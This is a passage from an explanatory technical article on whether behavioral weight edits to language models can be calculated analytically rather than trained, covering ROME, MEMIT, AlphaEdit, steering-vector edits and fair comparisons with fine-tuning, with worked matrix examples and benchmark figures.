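# Can behavioral weight edits be constructed analytically instead of found by training?

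## What is the difference between constructing a weight edit and training one?

A weight edit is a change to an existing neural network's numerical parameters, or weights, that alters its behavior. Language models, which generate text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, have millions to trillions of weights. Developers usually change them by fine-tuning, in which an optimizer repeatedly adjusts the weights to make a set of example texts more probable. Some methods calculate the change instead. A researcher runs the model on chosen text, measures its internal state, puts the measurements into a formula and adds the result to the weights.

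Constructing an edit and training one both produce a weight delta, the difference between the weights after and before the change, and the two deltas can have the same shape and size. We can therefore ask how much of fine-tuning is search. Its many small steps may find a change that nobody could have calculated in advance, or they may be a slow way to reach one that could have been calculated from a few measurements.

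### Matrices and the residual stream

Most of a language model's weights are in matrices. A matrix W turns an input vector a (a list of numbers) into an output vector y = Wa. Each number in y is a weighted sum of the numbers in a.

The transformer, the design behind most current language models, arranges these matrices around one running vector per token, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) calls the residual stream. The stream starts as a vector representing the token. Each layer then applies an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each token separately. Both blocks take their input from the stream through a linear projection and add their result back to it. The stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the token's original vector and everything the earlier layers have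 added. What a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

*The Geometry of Learning* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026) sorts the matrices by whether they read from the residual stream or write to it. The query and key matrices, W_Q and W_K, read from the stream to compute how strongly each token attends to every other token. The attention output projection W_O and the MLP down-projection W_2 write to it. The value matrix W_V and the MLP's input matrix W_1 also read from the stream, but their results return to it only through W_O or W_2. Write matrices are convenient to edit because their outputs are in the same space as the stream, so a researcher can insert a direction measured in the stream directly into the output side of such a matrix.

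The last matrix is the unembedding, W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying it by the final stream vector gives each token a score, and a further step turns the scores into probabilities. Moving this vector in a direction raises the scores of the tokens whose rows point the same way.

### How training finds a delta

Training needs a loss, a number that is high when the model gave low probability to the token that came next. The gradient of the loss contains one derivative for each weight, which measures how fast the loss changes as that weight changes. One backward pass through the network computes the whole gradient.

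The gradient for a single matrix W is a sum of one product per token. If y_t = W a_t is the output at token t and δ_t is the derivative of the loss with respect to y_t, the token contributes δ_t a_tᵀ, a column times a row. The error signal δ starts at the unembedding, W_U. Ruscio and Thompson write the gradient at the vector entering W_U as W_Uᵀ(p − e_y), where p lists the probabilities the model gave and e_y has a one at the correct token and zeros elsewhere. This gradient is close to zero when the model already gives the correct token a probability near one, so the model gets almost no error signal from that example.

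Fine-tuning repeats this. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes it as moving from the original weights Φ₀ to Φ₀ + ΔΦ "by repeatedly following the gradient". Every step changes the model, so the next step starts from slightly different activations and errors. Common optimizers also rescale each coordinate, blend in earlier gradients and shrink the weights a little. The trained delta is the sum of all these changes. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) calls this delta a task vector, τ = θ_ft − θ_pre, the fine-tuned weights minus the original ones, and uses it to edit models. Adding λτ to the original weights with λ = 1 reproduces the fine-tuned model, and a negative λ moves away from what that model learned.

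A column times a row, as in the gradient formula, is the simplest kind of matrix. With u = (2, 0, −1) and k = (1, 3):

```
       [  2 ]              [  2   6 ]
ukᵀ =  [  0 ]  [ 1  3 ] =  [  0   0 ]
       [ −1 ]              [ −1  −3 ]
```

Every row is a multiple of k and every column is a multiple of u, so the matrix has rank one. The input (1, 1) has inner product 4 with k, so the output is 4u = (8, 0, −4). The input (3, −1) has inner product 0 with k, so the output is zero. The matrix only adds one output direction, u, in proportion to one feature of the input, its inner product with k. A matrix of rank r is a sum of r rank-one matrices and cannot be written as a sum of fewer.

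Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, trains a delta of this restricted kind. Hu and colleagues freeze the original matrix W₀ and train two thin matrices, B and A, whose product BA is the delta, so the model computes with W₀ + BA. The inner dimension r that B and A share is the rank. B starts at zero, so the delta does too. A square matrix of width 12,288, the width of OpenAI's GPT-3, has about 151 million entries, while a rank-one delta for it has 24,576 numbers to train. After training, one can add BA to W₀ and run the model exactly as before.

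A rank-one LoRA adapter and a rank-one constructed edit are the same kind of object, an outer product of two vectors. Training finds the adapter's vectors, while the edit's vectors are calculated analytically.

### What a construction has to replace

A constructed edit is a weight delta that a formula computes from measurements of the model, without repeated gradient steps on the weights. *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) writes the rank-one case as ΔW = λukᵀ. The output direction u determines what changes in the residual stream. The input direction k determines which inputs trigger the change, through the inner product kᵀh with the incoming activation h. The number λ sets the strength of the change.

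One common source for u is a steering vector, a direction in activation space that shifts behavior when added to the stream and is usually a difference of averages. In *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026) average a layer's activations over the tokens of each response, then over all responses that show a trait, and subtract the same average for responses that do not. Ordinary steering adds the vector while the model runs and does not change the weights, so making the change permanent requires a further formula. Another construction, the projection edit, removes a unit direction u from a matrix by replacing W with W − uuᵀW. The change to W also has the form λukᵀ, with k = Wᵀu and λ = −1. Once u is given, the only remaining choice is which matrices to edit.

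Training determines what information a weight edit contains, where in the model it goes and how strong it is, all at once. Someone constructing an edit has to determine each of these another way.

A trained delta gets its information from the examples through both factors of δ_t a_tᵀ. The activation a_t represents what the model was processing, and δ_t represents how its prediction was wrong. A difference of averages uses much less information, because it depends on which group each response belongs to but not on which token should have come at each position.

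In training, the gradient determines where the edit goes, since one backward pass computes a derivative for every matrix in every layer, and later steps can change it. A constructed edit requires a separate choice of matrices, which may be based on earlier research, trying several layers, or a formula. Sun and colleagues, for instance, compute the cosine between the steering vector and the average output of each attention head and MLP neuron, and edit only the components whose cosine is far enough from zero.

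In training, the strength of an edit depends on the learning rate and the number of steps, but it is also partly self-regulating because the error p − e_y shrinks on examples the model has learned. An edit computed once from a formula lacks this feedback, and so does a trained direction when it is reused at another scale. Ilharco and colleagues, for example, choose the scale λ of their task vectors using held-out validation data.

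### How much search a method uses

Search here means choosing weights by trying or improving candidates against a score. Gradient descent is search, and so is testing five edit strengths and keeping the best. Methods for editing behavior can be roughly ordered by what they use.

| What the method consumes | What it gets back | What is still a choice or a trial |
|---|---|---|
| Forward passes only | Activations to average or correlate | Layer and strength, fixed in advance |
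| One backward pass | One derivative per weight | Step size; no correction afterwards |
| Inner optimization of a target vector | An activation that would produce the desired output | Gradient steps on the vector, none on the weights |
| Sweep over layers and strengths | One score per finished edit | The best-scoring edit wins |
| An agent's trial edits | Scores, plus any measurement the agent requests | The agent redesigns the edit after each result |
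| Hundreds or thousands of gradient steps | New derivatives for every weight at each step | The whole delta |

The second row covers edits that start from a readout, which is a number computed from the model's internal state or output, such as the score of one token. The edit is meant to change this number. The gradient of the readout with respect to the weights, called its pullback, is the weight direction that changes the readout fastest, and one backward pass computes it.

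The third row covers the best-known methods for rewriting single facts. *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026) describes them as computing low-rank updates from forward-pass statistics and "gradient-optimized target vectors". Gradient descent first finds the target vector, and a formula then writes it into the matrix.

The newest method is weight-space programming, in which a language model agent inspects another network and writes changes to its weights without gradient training. The agent in *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (2026) can make up to 50 successful requests per search to run the model, build edits and evaluate them. *Self-WSP* (2026) has a model propose changes to its own weights and keeps a change only if the edited copy solves enough additional practice questions over two batches without doing worse on either. Neither procedure uses derivatives, but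 both use test results to improve the candidate edits. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) concludes that an edit which improves a benchmark "may have been found by search rather than by understanding".

These methods can't be ranked by their number of trials, because each trial in a sweep returns only a score or two for a whole edit, while each gradient step returns a derivative for every trainable weight. A sweep can easily evaluate more candidates than a short fine-tuning run has steps. Perin and colleagues, for example, train one of their comparison methods for only 100 update steps and test 125 settings of a gradient-free one. But a sweep can only choose a few settings, not millions of individual weights. If a handful of scores is enough to finish an edit, the measurements already contained most of what it needed.

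"Training-free" in a paper's title or abstract often covers several rows of the table. Sun and colleagues call their method training-free and closed-form, and it produces the delta in a single step once three settings are chosen. To choose them, they try five values of each, or 125 combinations, and discard any combination that makes the model repeat itself or produce nonsense on 20 short prompts. They then search a finer grid for each model and behavior, which adds another 125 combinations in one safety experiment. The search uses held-out data and takes minutes.

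Perin and colleagues' method needs less tuning but more preparation. For each trait, they pair 20 questions with five prompts that encourage it and five that discourage it, then sample ten responses to each pairing, for a total of 2,000. A second language model grades the responses, and only those that are coherent and behave as intended go into the averages. The range of layers to edit comes from an earlier study of the same traits. They then try five edit strengths and keep the one that expresses the trait most strongly while the text stays above a set level of coherence. Neither method uses gradient steps to change the weights, so the label is fair, but it gives little indication of how much trial and selection went into the edit.

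### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A comparison between a constructed edit and a trained one should start from the same model and use the same tasks and method of generating and scoring answers. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Writing Weights or Training Them?*, point out that researchers have mostly studied direct edits and gradient methods separately and with different goals: they judge direct edits by whether they change a behavior without changing anything else, and gradient methods by how much of a new task the model learns.

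The two methods should also use the same examples. In Perin and colleagues' comparison, the constructed edit uses responses with and without the trait, while the task-vector baseline trains only on responses with it. A second trained baseline, contrastive weight steering, uses both sets and is the closer match. The comparison should also account for tuning effort, since a method with 125 attempts has more chances to look good than one with five. *PAWP-TTS* (2026), a paper on a small speech synthesizer, follows a stricter routine than most. It selects settings on validation data only, tests once on untouched items, and includes a control in which gradient descent fine-tunes the same parameters that the formula edits.

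Almost any large enough edit changes a model's behavior somehow, so an edit should be compared with random edits of the same size. Subtracting αuuᵀW changes the matrix by an amount of size α‖Wᵀu‖, which depends on how much W already writes along u. A random direction with the same strength α may therefore produce a much smaller edit. To correct for this, Ruscio and Thompson rescale their random edits, matrix by matrix, to the size of the real one.

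Yang and colleagues use a different control, shuffling the entries of the delta within each matrix. This preserves the values and overall size but destroys low rank, since a shuffled rank-one matrix is almost never rank one. *PAWP-TTS* uses a random rank-one edit of matched size, which preserves the rank but randomizes the directions. If an edit outperforms both controls, its effect comes from its specific directions.

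Tests for side effects should cover things the model could do before the edit. Yang and colleagues, whose target tasks concern spatial directions, also ask which of two points on a map is nearer to a third. They then ask the same questions with the coordinates relabelled as the prices and weights of products. If an edit hurts only the map version, the model is reacting to spatial wording, but if it hurts both, the edit has disturbed the arithmetic or the model's use of it. A stronger edit usually produces more of the intended change and more damage, so a comparison at a single strength can make either method look better than it is. It is better to compare side effects at equal success on the target tasks, or to plot side effects against success over a range of strengths.

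### Why equal behavior does not require equal weights

Different weights can produce the same behavior, so a mismatch between a constructed delta and a trained one doesn't show that the two edits behave differently. Elhage and colleagues note that the residual stream has no preferred set of axes, so rotating it, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. If R is the rotation, a write matrix W_O becomes RW_O and the unembedding becomes W_U Rᵀ. Their product W_U RᵀRW_O still equals W_U W_O, because RᵀR is the identity, even though the individual weights may all have changed.

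Two edits to the same starting model can also have the same effect on every tested input and different effects on others. Replacing k = (1, 3) with k′ = (4, 0) in the numerical example above gives a second edit. The input (1, 1) has inner product 4 with both vectors, so both edits add (8, 0, −4), and a test using only that input could not distinguish them. On the input (3, −1), the first edit adds nothing and the second adds (24, 0, −12).

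Two training methods can also reach the same accuracy through different weight changes. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) compared models that the two methods had brought to the same accuracy on a task. The weight matrices of the LoRA models had new singular vectors with large singular values, which are directions along which a matrix acts strongly, that resembled none in the original matrices. The fully fine-tuned models had almost none of these. The two kinds of model also forgot different amounts of what they could do before. The location of the change can vary too, since Ruscio and Thompson find that training still works when they confine it to the read matrices or to the write matrices alone. A constructed edit in one layer's MLP may therefore do the same job as a trained delta spread over the attention blocks, and a low similarity between the two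 would not count against the constructed edit.

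## How does rank-one editing write an association into a layer, and what does it still optimise?

Rank-one editing changes a single matrix so that one chosen input produces one chosen output. Its best-known form is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to rewrite facts. A fact here consists of a subject, a relation and an object, such as the Space Needle, "is located in" and Seattle. After an edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris, the model should answer "Paris" however the question is worded, and it should still place other Seattle landmarks in Seattle.

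ROME calculates the input side of its edit but finds the output side by gradient descent. Some later methods calculate more of the edit, while others optimize more of it.

### An MLP layer as a memory

Meng, Bau and colleagues call the input vector to an MLP block's down-projection W_2 a key, k, and the output vector a value, v = W_2k. These are unrelated to the keys and values in attention. When the model processes a subject's name, the key represents the subject and the value is what the layer adds to the residual stream about it. From here on, W means W_2.

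Any matrix W can store key-value pairs in this way. If the keys are the columns of a matrix K and the values are the corresponding columns of V, W stores the pairs when WK ≈ V. A matrix that takes keys of length n can store n pairs exactly if their keys are linearly independent. With more pairs, it can usually only keep the total squared error small. The keys in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from OpenAI, have 6,400 entries, and a layer has to handle far more inputs than that. The associations overlap, so changing one generally changes others, and ROME's formula is designed to keep those other changes small.

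### Choosing where to write

Meng, Bau and colleagues used a method they call causal tracing to choose where to edit. They run the model on a fact and record its activations, then run it again with noise added to the subject's tokens, which usually stops the model from giving the correct answer. Finally, they repeat the noisy run with one activation restored to its recorded value and measure how much of the correct answer's probability returns.

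On 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL could complete, the noise cut the average probability of the correct token from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token, at layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 percentage points on average. Restoring the MLP outputs at that token across ten consecutive layers recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for the attention outputs. The researchers concluded that middle-layer MLPs recall facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name, and edited layer 18.

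Tracing results barely predicted how well ROME edits worked in GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, although they should if tracing reveals where a fact is stored. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested edits to 652 facts the model knew, applying ROME at nine layers. Each edit was scored by the fraction of the possible rise in the new answer's probability that it achieved. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in this score, and adding the fact's tracing result raised the figure to 94.8%. At layer 6, the default for GPT-J, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13).

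ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, so much of that 94.7% probably comes from the failure at the last layer. Tracing never explained more than a further 3.2% of the variance, even when they replaced ROME with fine-tuning or when the task was to erase or strengthen a fact. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that an edit in one can override what the others contribute. They do credit tracing with pointing to the right token, since ROME works better at the subject's last token than elsewhere. But someone still has to choose the layer by trying several.

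### Finding the key and the value

Computing the edit's key, k*, requires only forward passes. ROME places short random texts before the subject's name and averages the keys it reads at the name's last token. Meng, Bau and colleagues used 20 prefixes, half five tokens long and half ten. Without the prefixes, ROME's overall score on their main benchmark fell from 89.2 to 86.1, so averaging helps, but a single key already contains most of the information.

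The value, v*, has to make the later layers produce "Paris", and no average of the model's present activations for the Space Needle contains that information. ROME gets it by gradient descent. It replaces the MLP's output at the subject's last token with a free vector z, runs the rest of the model, and adjusts z to lower this loss:

```
average over prefixes of  −log P(new object | prefix + prompt)
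  +  a penalty if predictions after "[subject] is a" change
```

The penalty is meant to preserve the model's knowledge that the Space Needle is a tower while the edit changes its location to Paris. The optimizer is Adam, which is also commonly used for fine-tuning. It takes at most 20 steps and stops early once the loss falls below 0.05. All the weights stay frozen while it runs. In GPT-2 XL, z has 1,600 entries, while the matrix that ROME will change has about ten million. ROME therefore still needs a small search, but only to find what the layer should output for one input.

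Even this search can be skipped when the model already produces the desired output in another sentence. Raunak and Menezes (2022, *Rank-One Editing of Encoder-Decoder Models*) edited an English-to-German translation model that, for example, rendered "yards" as "Meter" in one sentence but translated it correctly in another. They read the value from the correctly translated sentence and wrote it to the key from the mistranslated one, without any gradient steps.

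Raunak and Menezes still had to search for the layer. They tried the edit at each encoder layer, and it worked at only a few. Their edits fixed one hallucinated translation, 8 of 10 test sentences with a memorized output, and all 10 with an error learned from bad training data, but only 2 of 10 with the "yards" error. The edits also damaged translation in general, though randomly dropping part of each update reduced the damage. For the bad-data error, BLEU (a standard score for translation quality) fell from 32.9 to 17.4 without this step and to 29.8 with it. A borrowed value can thus work, but the procedure, unlike ROME's optimization, doesn't check that the later layers will respond to the value as intended in its new context.

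### Solving for the edit

With k* and v* fixed, ROME looks for a new matrix Ŵ that returns v* for k* and otherwise stores the old pairs as well as possible:

```
minimize ‖ŴK − V‖²   subject to   Ŵk* = v*
```

This is least squares with a linear constraint. Attach a vector of multipliers Λ to the constraint and set the derivative of ½‖ŴK − V‖² − Λᵀ(Ŵk* − v*) with respect to Ŵ to zero. This gives ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk*ᵀ. If the original W was the best solution without the constraint, it satisfies WKKᵀ = VKᵀ. Subtract the second equation from the first, and write Δ for Ŵ − W and C for KKᵀ:

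```
ΔC = Λk*ᵀ,   so   Δ = Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ
```

The constraint requires Δk* = v* − Wk*, which determines Λ. The result is

```
Δ = (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)
```

The unknown values V no longer appear, and the unknown keys appear only through C, which is their covariance (without subtracting the mean) up to a constant factor. That factor cancels, so C can be estimated from a sample. Meng, Bau and colleagues use 100,000 keys from Wikipedia text.

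The formula doesn't require W to be exactly at the least-squares optimum, which training is unlikely to have reached. Among all edits that satisfy the constraint, Δ also minimizes ‖ΔK‖², the total squared change in the layer's outputs over the old keys.

A small case shows what C does. Let W be the 2 × 2 identity, k* = (1, 1), v* = (2, 0) and C = diag(4, 1), so that typical keys are much larger along the first coordinate than along the second. The layer now returns (1, 1) for k*, which leaves a residual v* − Wk* of (1, −1). Next, C⁻¹k* = (0.25, 1), and its inner product with k* is 1.25. Therefore

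```
       1    [  1 ]                  [  0.2   0.8 ]
Δ =  ————   [ −1 ]  [ 0.25  1 ]  =  [ −0.2  −0.8 ]
     1.25
```

The edited matrix W + Δ maps (1, 1) to (2, 0), as required. The output for (1, 0), along the common direction, shifts by only (0.2, −0.2), while the output for (0, 1), along the rare one, shifts by (0.8, −0.8). Without the covariance (C = identity), every entry of Δ would be 0.5 or −0.5. That edit is smaller as a matrix, since its squared entries sum to 1.0 instead of 1.36, but it changes the old outputs more, by 2.5 instead of 1.6 when weighted by how large the keys are in each direction.

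Choosing v* sets the output direction of the edit, because Δk* = v* − Wk*. ROME is therefore close to training a rank-one LoRA adapter whose input vector is frozen at C⁻¹k*. Unlike LoRA training, however, ROME's gradient descent changes the activation only at the subject's last token. The finished edit acts on every token whose key has a nonzero inner product with C⁻¹k*, and only the covariance C limits its effect on the other tokens.

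The finished edit can also leave a trace in the weights. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* that the strongest singular component of an edited matrix in GPT-2 XL pointed almost exactly along the edit (a cosine similarity of 0.98). In Llama 3 8B, the similarity was only 0.20 because the edit was spread over several strong components. Removing the top 11 components restored the original prediction for 94.5% of edits in GPT-2 XL, and removing the top 15 did so for 80% in Llama 3. Shuttleworth and colleagues observed that LoRA training can also add large new singular directions, so these directions are not unique to constructed edits.

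### Writing thousands of facts

The ROME formula handles one fact at a time. For batches, Meng, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, developed MEMIT, which replaces the hard constraint with a sum of errors on old and new associations. If K₁ holds the new keys and R holds the differences between the new values and the layer's present outputs, the solution is

```
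Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹
```

Here C₀ is the estimated covariance multiplied by a weight λ, typically 15,000, which sets how much the old associations count. The edit now balances the old associations against the new one, so it usually falls short of its target. In the small case above, with C₀ = diag(4, 1), the denominator becomes 1 + 1.25, and the output for k* moves only 1.25/2.25, or 56%, of the way to v*.

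MEMIT also spreads its edits over several layers, 3 to 8 in GPT-J. Gradient descent first finds, separately for each fact, a target for the residual stream at the last of these layers, so ten thousand facts require ten thousand small optimizations before any weight changes. The algorithm then edits layer 3 to add a sixth of the difference between the target and the current state. It runs the model again, edits layer 4 to add a fifth of the remaining difference, and continues this way up to layer 8.

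On 10,000 true facts from zsRE, a question-answering dataset, MEMIT made GPT-J give the new answer 96.7% of the time, compared with 21.0% for 10,000 ROME edits applied in a row. One pass of the formula may still leave many edits incomplete. *Resolving UnderEdit & OverEdit with Iterative & Neighbor-Assisted Model Editing* (2025) reports an experiment in which the new answer was the model's top prediction for 69% of facts after one MEMIT pass, 98% after two and 100% after three. Accuracy on neighboring facts fell from 32% to 23% over the same passes. Repeating ROME on that model destroyed its ability to predict text. Its perplexity, which rises as predictions get worse, went from about 55 to over 8,000 after the first pass.

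Editing in facts one after another is harder, because each new edit can disturb the earlier ones. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that performance on neighboring facts declined steadily under both ROME and MEMIT as edits accumulated, although ROME lost almost three times as many of its earlier edits as MEMIT.

AlphaEdit, by Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, is a response to this problem. Instead of weighing old associations against new ones, it writes only along input directions that the old keys barely use. From the keys of 100,000 Wikipedia facts, it computes the covariance matrix, keeps the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are below 0.01, and builds a projection P onto them. Any edit multiplied by P then leaves the layer's outputs for the old keys almost unchanged. The formula becomes

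```
Δ = RK₁ᵀP(K_pK_pᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹
```

where K_p holds the keys of previous edits and the identity I comes from a penalty on the size of the edit. In the small case, both input directions are in use, so AlphaEdit would have nowhere to write. Real layers have thousands of directions, and enough of them are nearly idle.

After 2,000 sequential edits to Llama 3 8B, 98.9% of AlphaEdit's edits succeeded, compared with 65.7% of MEMIT's. On GPT-J, the figures were 99.7% and 98.6%. The edits came from CounterFact, a dataset of false statements that Meng, Bau and colleagues built for testing editors, and an edit counted as successful if it made the new object more probable than the old one. Both methods still use gradient descent to find the target vectors, and AlphaEdit changes only the formula for writing them into the weights.

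### Were constructed edits ever better than fine-tuning?

The reputation of these methods rests largely on a comparison in the original ROME paper. The paper scores each editor on the edited statement (efficacy), on paraphrases of it (generalization) and on statements about similar subjects, or neighbors, that should not change (specificity), then combines the three scores in a harmonic mean. On 7,500 CounterFact edits to GPT-2 XL, each made to a fresh copy of the model, ROME scored 100% on edited statements, 96.4% on paraphrases and 75.4% on neighbors. Fine-tuning one layer also scored 100% on edited statements, but 87.9% on paraphrases and 40.4% on neighbors. Capping how far each weight could move during fine-tuning raised the neighbor score to 70.3% but lowered the paraphrase score to 48.7%.

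These numbers are sound, but the methods did not use the same information. The fine-tuning baseline trained on the statement alone until its loss fell to 0.03. ROME also used random prefixes, a penalty for changing the model's predictions about what the subject is, and the covariance of 100,000 Wikipedia keys. So the experiment could not separate the benefit of the formula from the benefit of having information about what to preserve.

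Gangadhar and Stratos (2024), in *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning*, supplied the missing information as training data. They computed the loss only on the new object, not on the words before it. For each edit, they added 15 copies of the prompt with random text in front and 20 unrelated facts that should stay unchanged. With 10,000 edits, this made 360,000 training examples, and they trained a LoRA adapter for GPT-J on them. The table gives their CounterFact results, which are in percent except in the last two columns. Fluency measures the variety of word sequences in generated text and drops when a model repeats itself.

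| Method | Edited statements | Paraphrases | Neighbors | Combined score | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 85.8 | 619.9 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 79.6 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 52.8 | 626.1 |
| Loss on new object only | 97.1 | 62.1 | 34.7 | 54.3 | 563.6 |
| … plus random prefixes | 100.0 | 92.5 | 38.0 | 63.7 | 550.7 |
| … plus unrelated facts | 98.8 | 93.6 | 72.0 | 86.5 | 352.0 |

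Most of the improvement on neighbors came from the unrelated facts, which play roughly the same role in fine-tuning as C does in the formula. Training only layers 3 to 5, without LoRA, raised the combined score to 91.1 but made the text repetitive (last row). Adding ordinary Wikipedia text to the training loss brought fluency back to 609.2, with a combined score of 84.8. For single edits to GPT-2 XL, ROME still scored higher on CounterFact (89.2 to 83.1), while Gangadhar and Stratos's fine-tuning scored higher on zsRE (51.4 to 47.9). A fine-tuned edit took about 1.4 seconds, and Meng, Bau and colleagues report about two seconds for ROME, so the formula has no clear advantage in speed either.

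Another flaw in the usual baseline was the order of training. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) found that editing studies typically trained on one fact until the model had memorized it, then moved on to the next without returning. Ordinary fine-tuning passes over the whole dataset several times. Switching to this order, with nothing else changed, raised the success of one fine-tuning method on 1,000 zsRE facts from 75.3% to 99.7% in Llama 3 8B and from 41.1% to 100% in Mistral 7B. Updating on small batches instead of single facts then reduced the damage to the model's general abilities.

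Their full method, LocFT-BF, also picks which matrix to train. They tested every layer with five choices of module, for 160 candidates in Llama 3 8B. Nearly all of these reached near-perfect success on the edited facts, much as Hase and colleagues had seen with ROME. The candidates differed mainly in how well the edit carried over to paraphrases and how much general ability the model kept. On 3,000 zsRE facts in Llama 3 8B, LocFT-BF reached 99.0% on edited questions and 75.8% on paraphrases, compared with 64.5% and 40.6% for AlphaEdit. LocFT-BF scored 57.0 on a set of general benchmarks, compared with 57.3 for the unedited model. AlphaEdit scored only 3.3% on Mistral 7B and 2.7% on Qwen2.5 7B. LocFT-BF also wrote 100,000 facts into a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model with 99.8% success.

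This comparison favors fine-tuning in two ways. Fine-tuning returns to every fact in each pass over the data, while a sequential editor can't revisit a batch after writing it. Yang, Tang and colleagues also measure general ability but not neighboring facts, where the original fine-tuning baseline did worst. Their scores are not comparable with AlphaEdit's, because they let the model generate the whole answer, whereas the usual scoring supplies the correct earlier tokens at each step. Even so, a gap of more than 30 points on the edited facts themselves is hard to attribute to these choices. The old claim that constructed edits beat fine-tuning is therefore no longer tenable for large batches of facts. When there is only one fact and no other training data, the formula still makes good use of a covariance matrix that can be computed once and reused.

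### Facts that depend on other facts

An edited association may still fail when a question needs it as one step of several. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests GPT-J, edited with ROME, on questions that chain two facts, such as "Which country is the tallest building in the world located in?" The edit changed either the first fact (which building is tallest) or the second (where that building is). A prompt encouraged the model to answer without writing out intermediate steps.

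After an edit to the first fact at layer 5, GPT-J correctly answered a reworded question about that fact 92.5% of the time and a question about the other fact 90.8% of the time, but it correctly answered a question combining both facts only 28.3% of the time. After edits to the second fact, accuracy on the combined question was 3.9%. The model has to identify the building before it can look up the country, and by then it may have passed the layer where the second fact was edited. Editing at layer 20 raised accuracy on the combined question to 10.0% for second facts but lowered it to 3.3% for first facts, partly because late edits generalise poorly to new wordings.

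He and colleagues then wrote the same fact into six layers at once. Average accuracy on the combined questions rose from 16.1% to 31.6%, but specificity on CounterFact fell from 76.3% to 17.0% and the generated text became repetitive. Accuracy rose from 3.9% to 39.8% when the second fact was edited, but fell from 28.3% to 23.3% when the first fact was edited. When the second fact is edited, the right answer to the combined question is the edited object itself, so a model that gives this object too readily will get some questions right without chaining the two facts. This explanation fits the drop in the model's accuracy on the unedited first fact, from 74.9% to 50.1%, in the same condition.

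All these results compare ROME edits with one another. They don't show whether a trained edit would chain better, or how often unedited GPT-J can combine two facts it can recall separately.

### Returning to optimization of the weights

The multi-layer methods optimize a target activation, then use a formula to edit the weights so that they approximately produce it. In *DOW-KE*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that when AlphaEdit was used on Llama 3 8B, about a third of the intended change in the residual stream was still missing after all five layers had been edited. Each layer wrote only about half of its assigned share because the formula also has to preserve old associations. Later layers then weakened and distorted the change.

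Making every update larger did not help, because specificity and success on the edited facts moved in opposite directions. Choosing each layer's targets more carefully barely changed the shortfall. Chen, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the shortfall comes from solving each layer locally, because no step checks whether the finished weights produce the desired answer.

In terms of a rank-one edit λukᵀ, DOW-KE still calculates the input vector k but trains the output vector u. The AlphaEdit and MEMIT updates both have the form Δ = RB, where R contains the output vectors and B depends only on the keys and the covariance. DOW-KE computes B in much the same way, with a projection that blocks the input directions most used by other text. It replaces R with a free matrix A in each edited layer and trains these matrices together by backpropagating the loss on the new answers through the whole model.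 Another projection keeps the outputs away from directions that unrelated knowledge uses. Unlike gradient shortcuts that use a single backward pass, DOW-KE takes repeated steps on the deployed weights, so it produces a trained delta, although one confined to a constructed set of input directions.

On 2,000 sequential CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, DOW-KE's combined score was 90.8, against 84.6 for AlphaEdit and 89.3 for BLUE, which optimizes a separate target activation at each of two layers. DOW-KE had the best score in five of six combinations of model and dataset, losing to BLUE on GPT-2 XL with CounterFact. Chen and colleagues tested the change more directly in an ablation that compared training the weights directly with the two-stage version, adjusting the edit strength until specificity was nearly equal, at about 78%. Direct training scored 95.6% on paraphrases, and the two-stage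 version scored 90.1%.

The fine-tuning score in their main table, a combined 62.2, comes from the AlphaEdit paper, so it is the kind of baseline that Yang, Tang and colleagues had already shown to be badly set up. They discuss LocFT-BF and LOKI, a June 2026 method that trains both sides of the update within a protected subspace, but they don't test against either. It is therefore still unclear, even for facts, whether calculating the input side in advance is better than training it.

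## When is a change in activations the same as a change in weights?

A prompt changes what a model does without changing its weights. The prompt's tokens alter the residual streams of later tokens through attention, so each layer receives a different input than it would without the prompt. A weight change can reproduce this effect exactly for any single input, but a permanent edit has to work on many inputs and can only approximate the effect across them.

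### The exact case

Let W be the matrix through which an MLP block reads its input (W_1, not the W_2 of the previous section). At some token, W receives the vector a without the prompt and a′ with it. A weight change ΔW can replace the prompt if (W + ΔW)a = Wa′. Many matrices satisfy this equation. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved that the smallest of them, measured by the sum of squared entries, is

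```
ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²
```

Multiplying ΔW by a gives W(a′ − a), because aᵀa = ‖a‖². Adding this to Wa gives Wa′, so the rest of the block receives the same numbers as it would with the prompt. This is ROME's formula with a as the key, Wa′ as the value and the identity in place of the covariance. ROME needs gradient descent to find the value, but here it comes from a forward pass with the prompt.

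For example, let W be the 2 × 2 identity, a = (2, 0) and a′ = (2, 1). The prompt adds (0, 1), and
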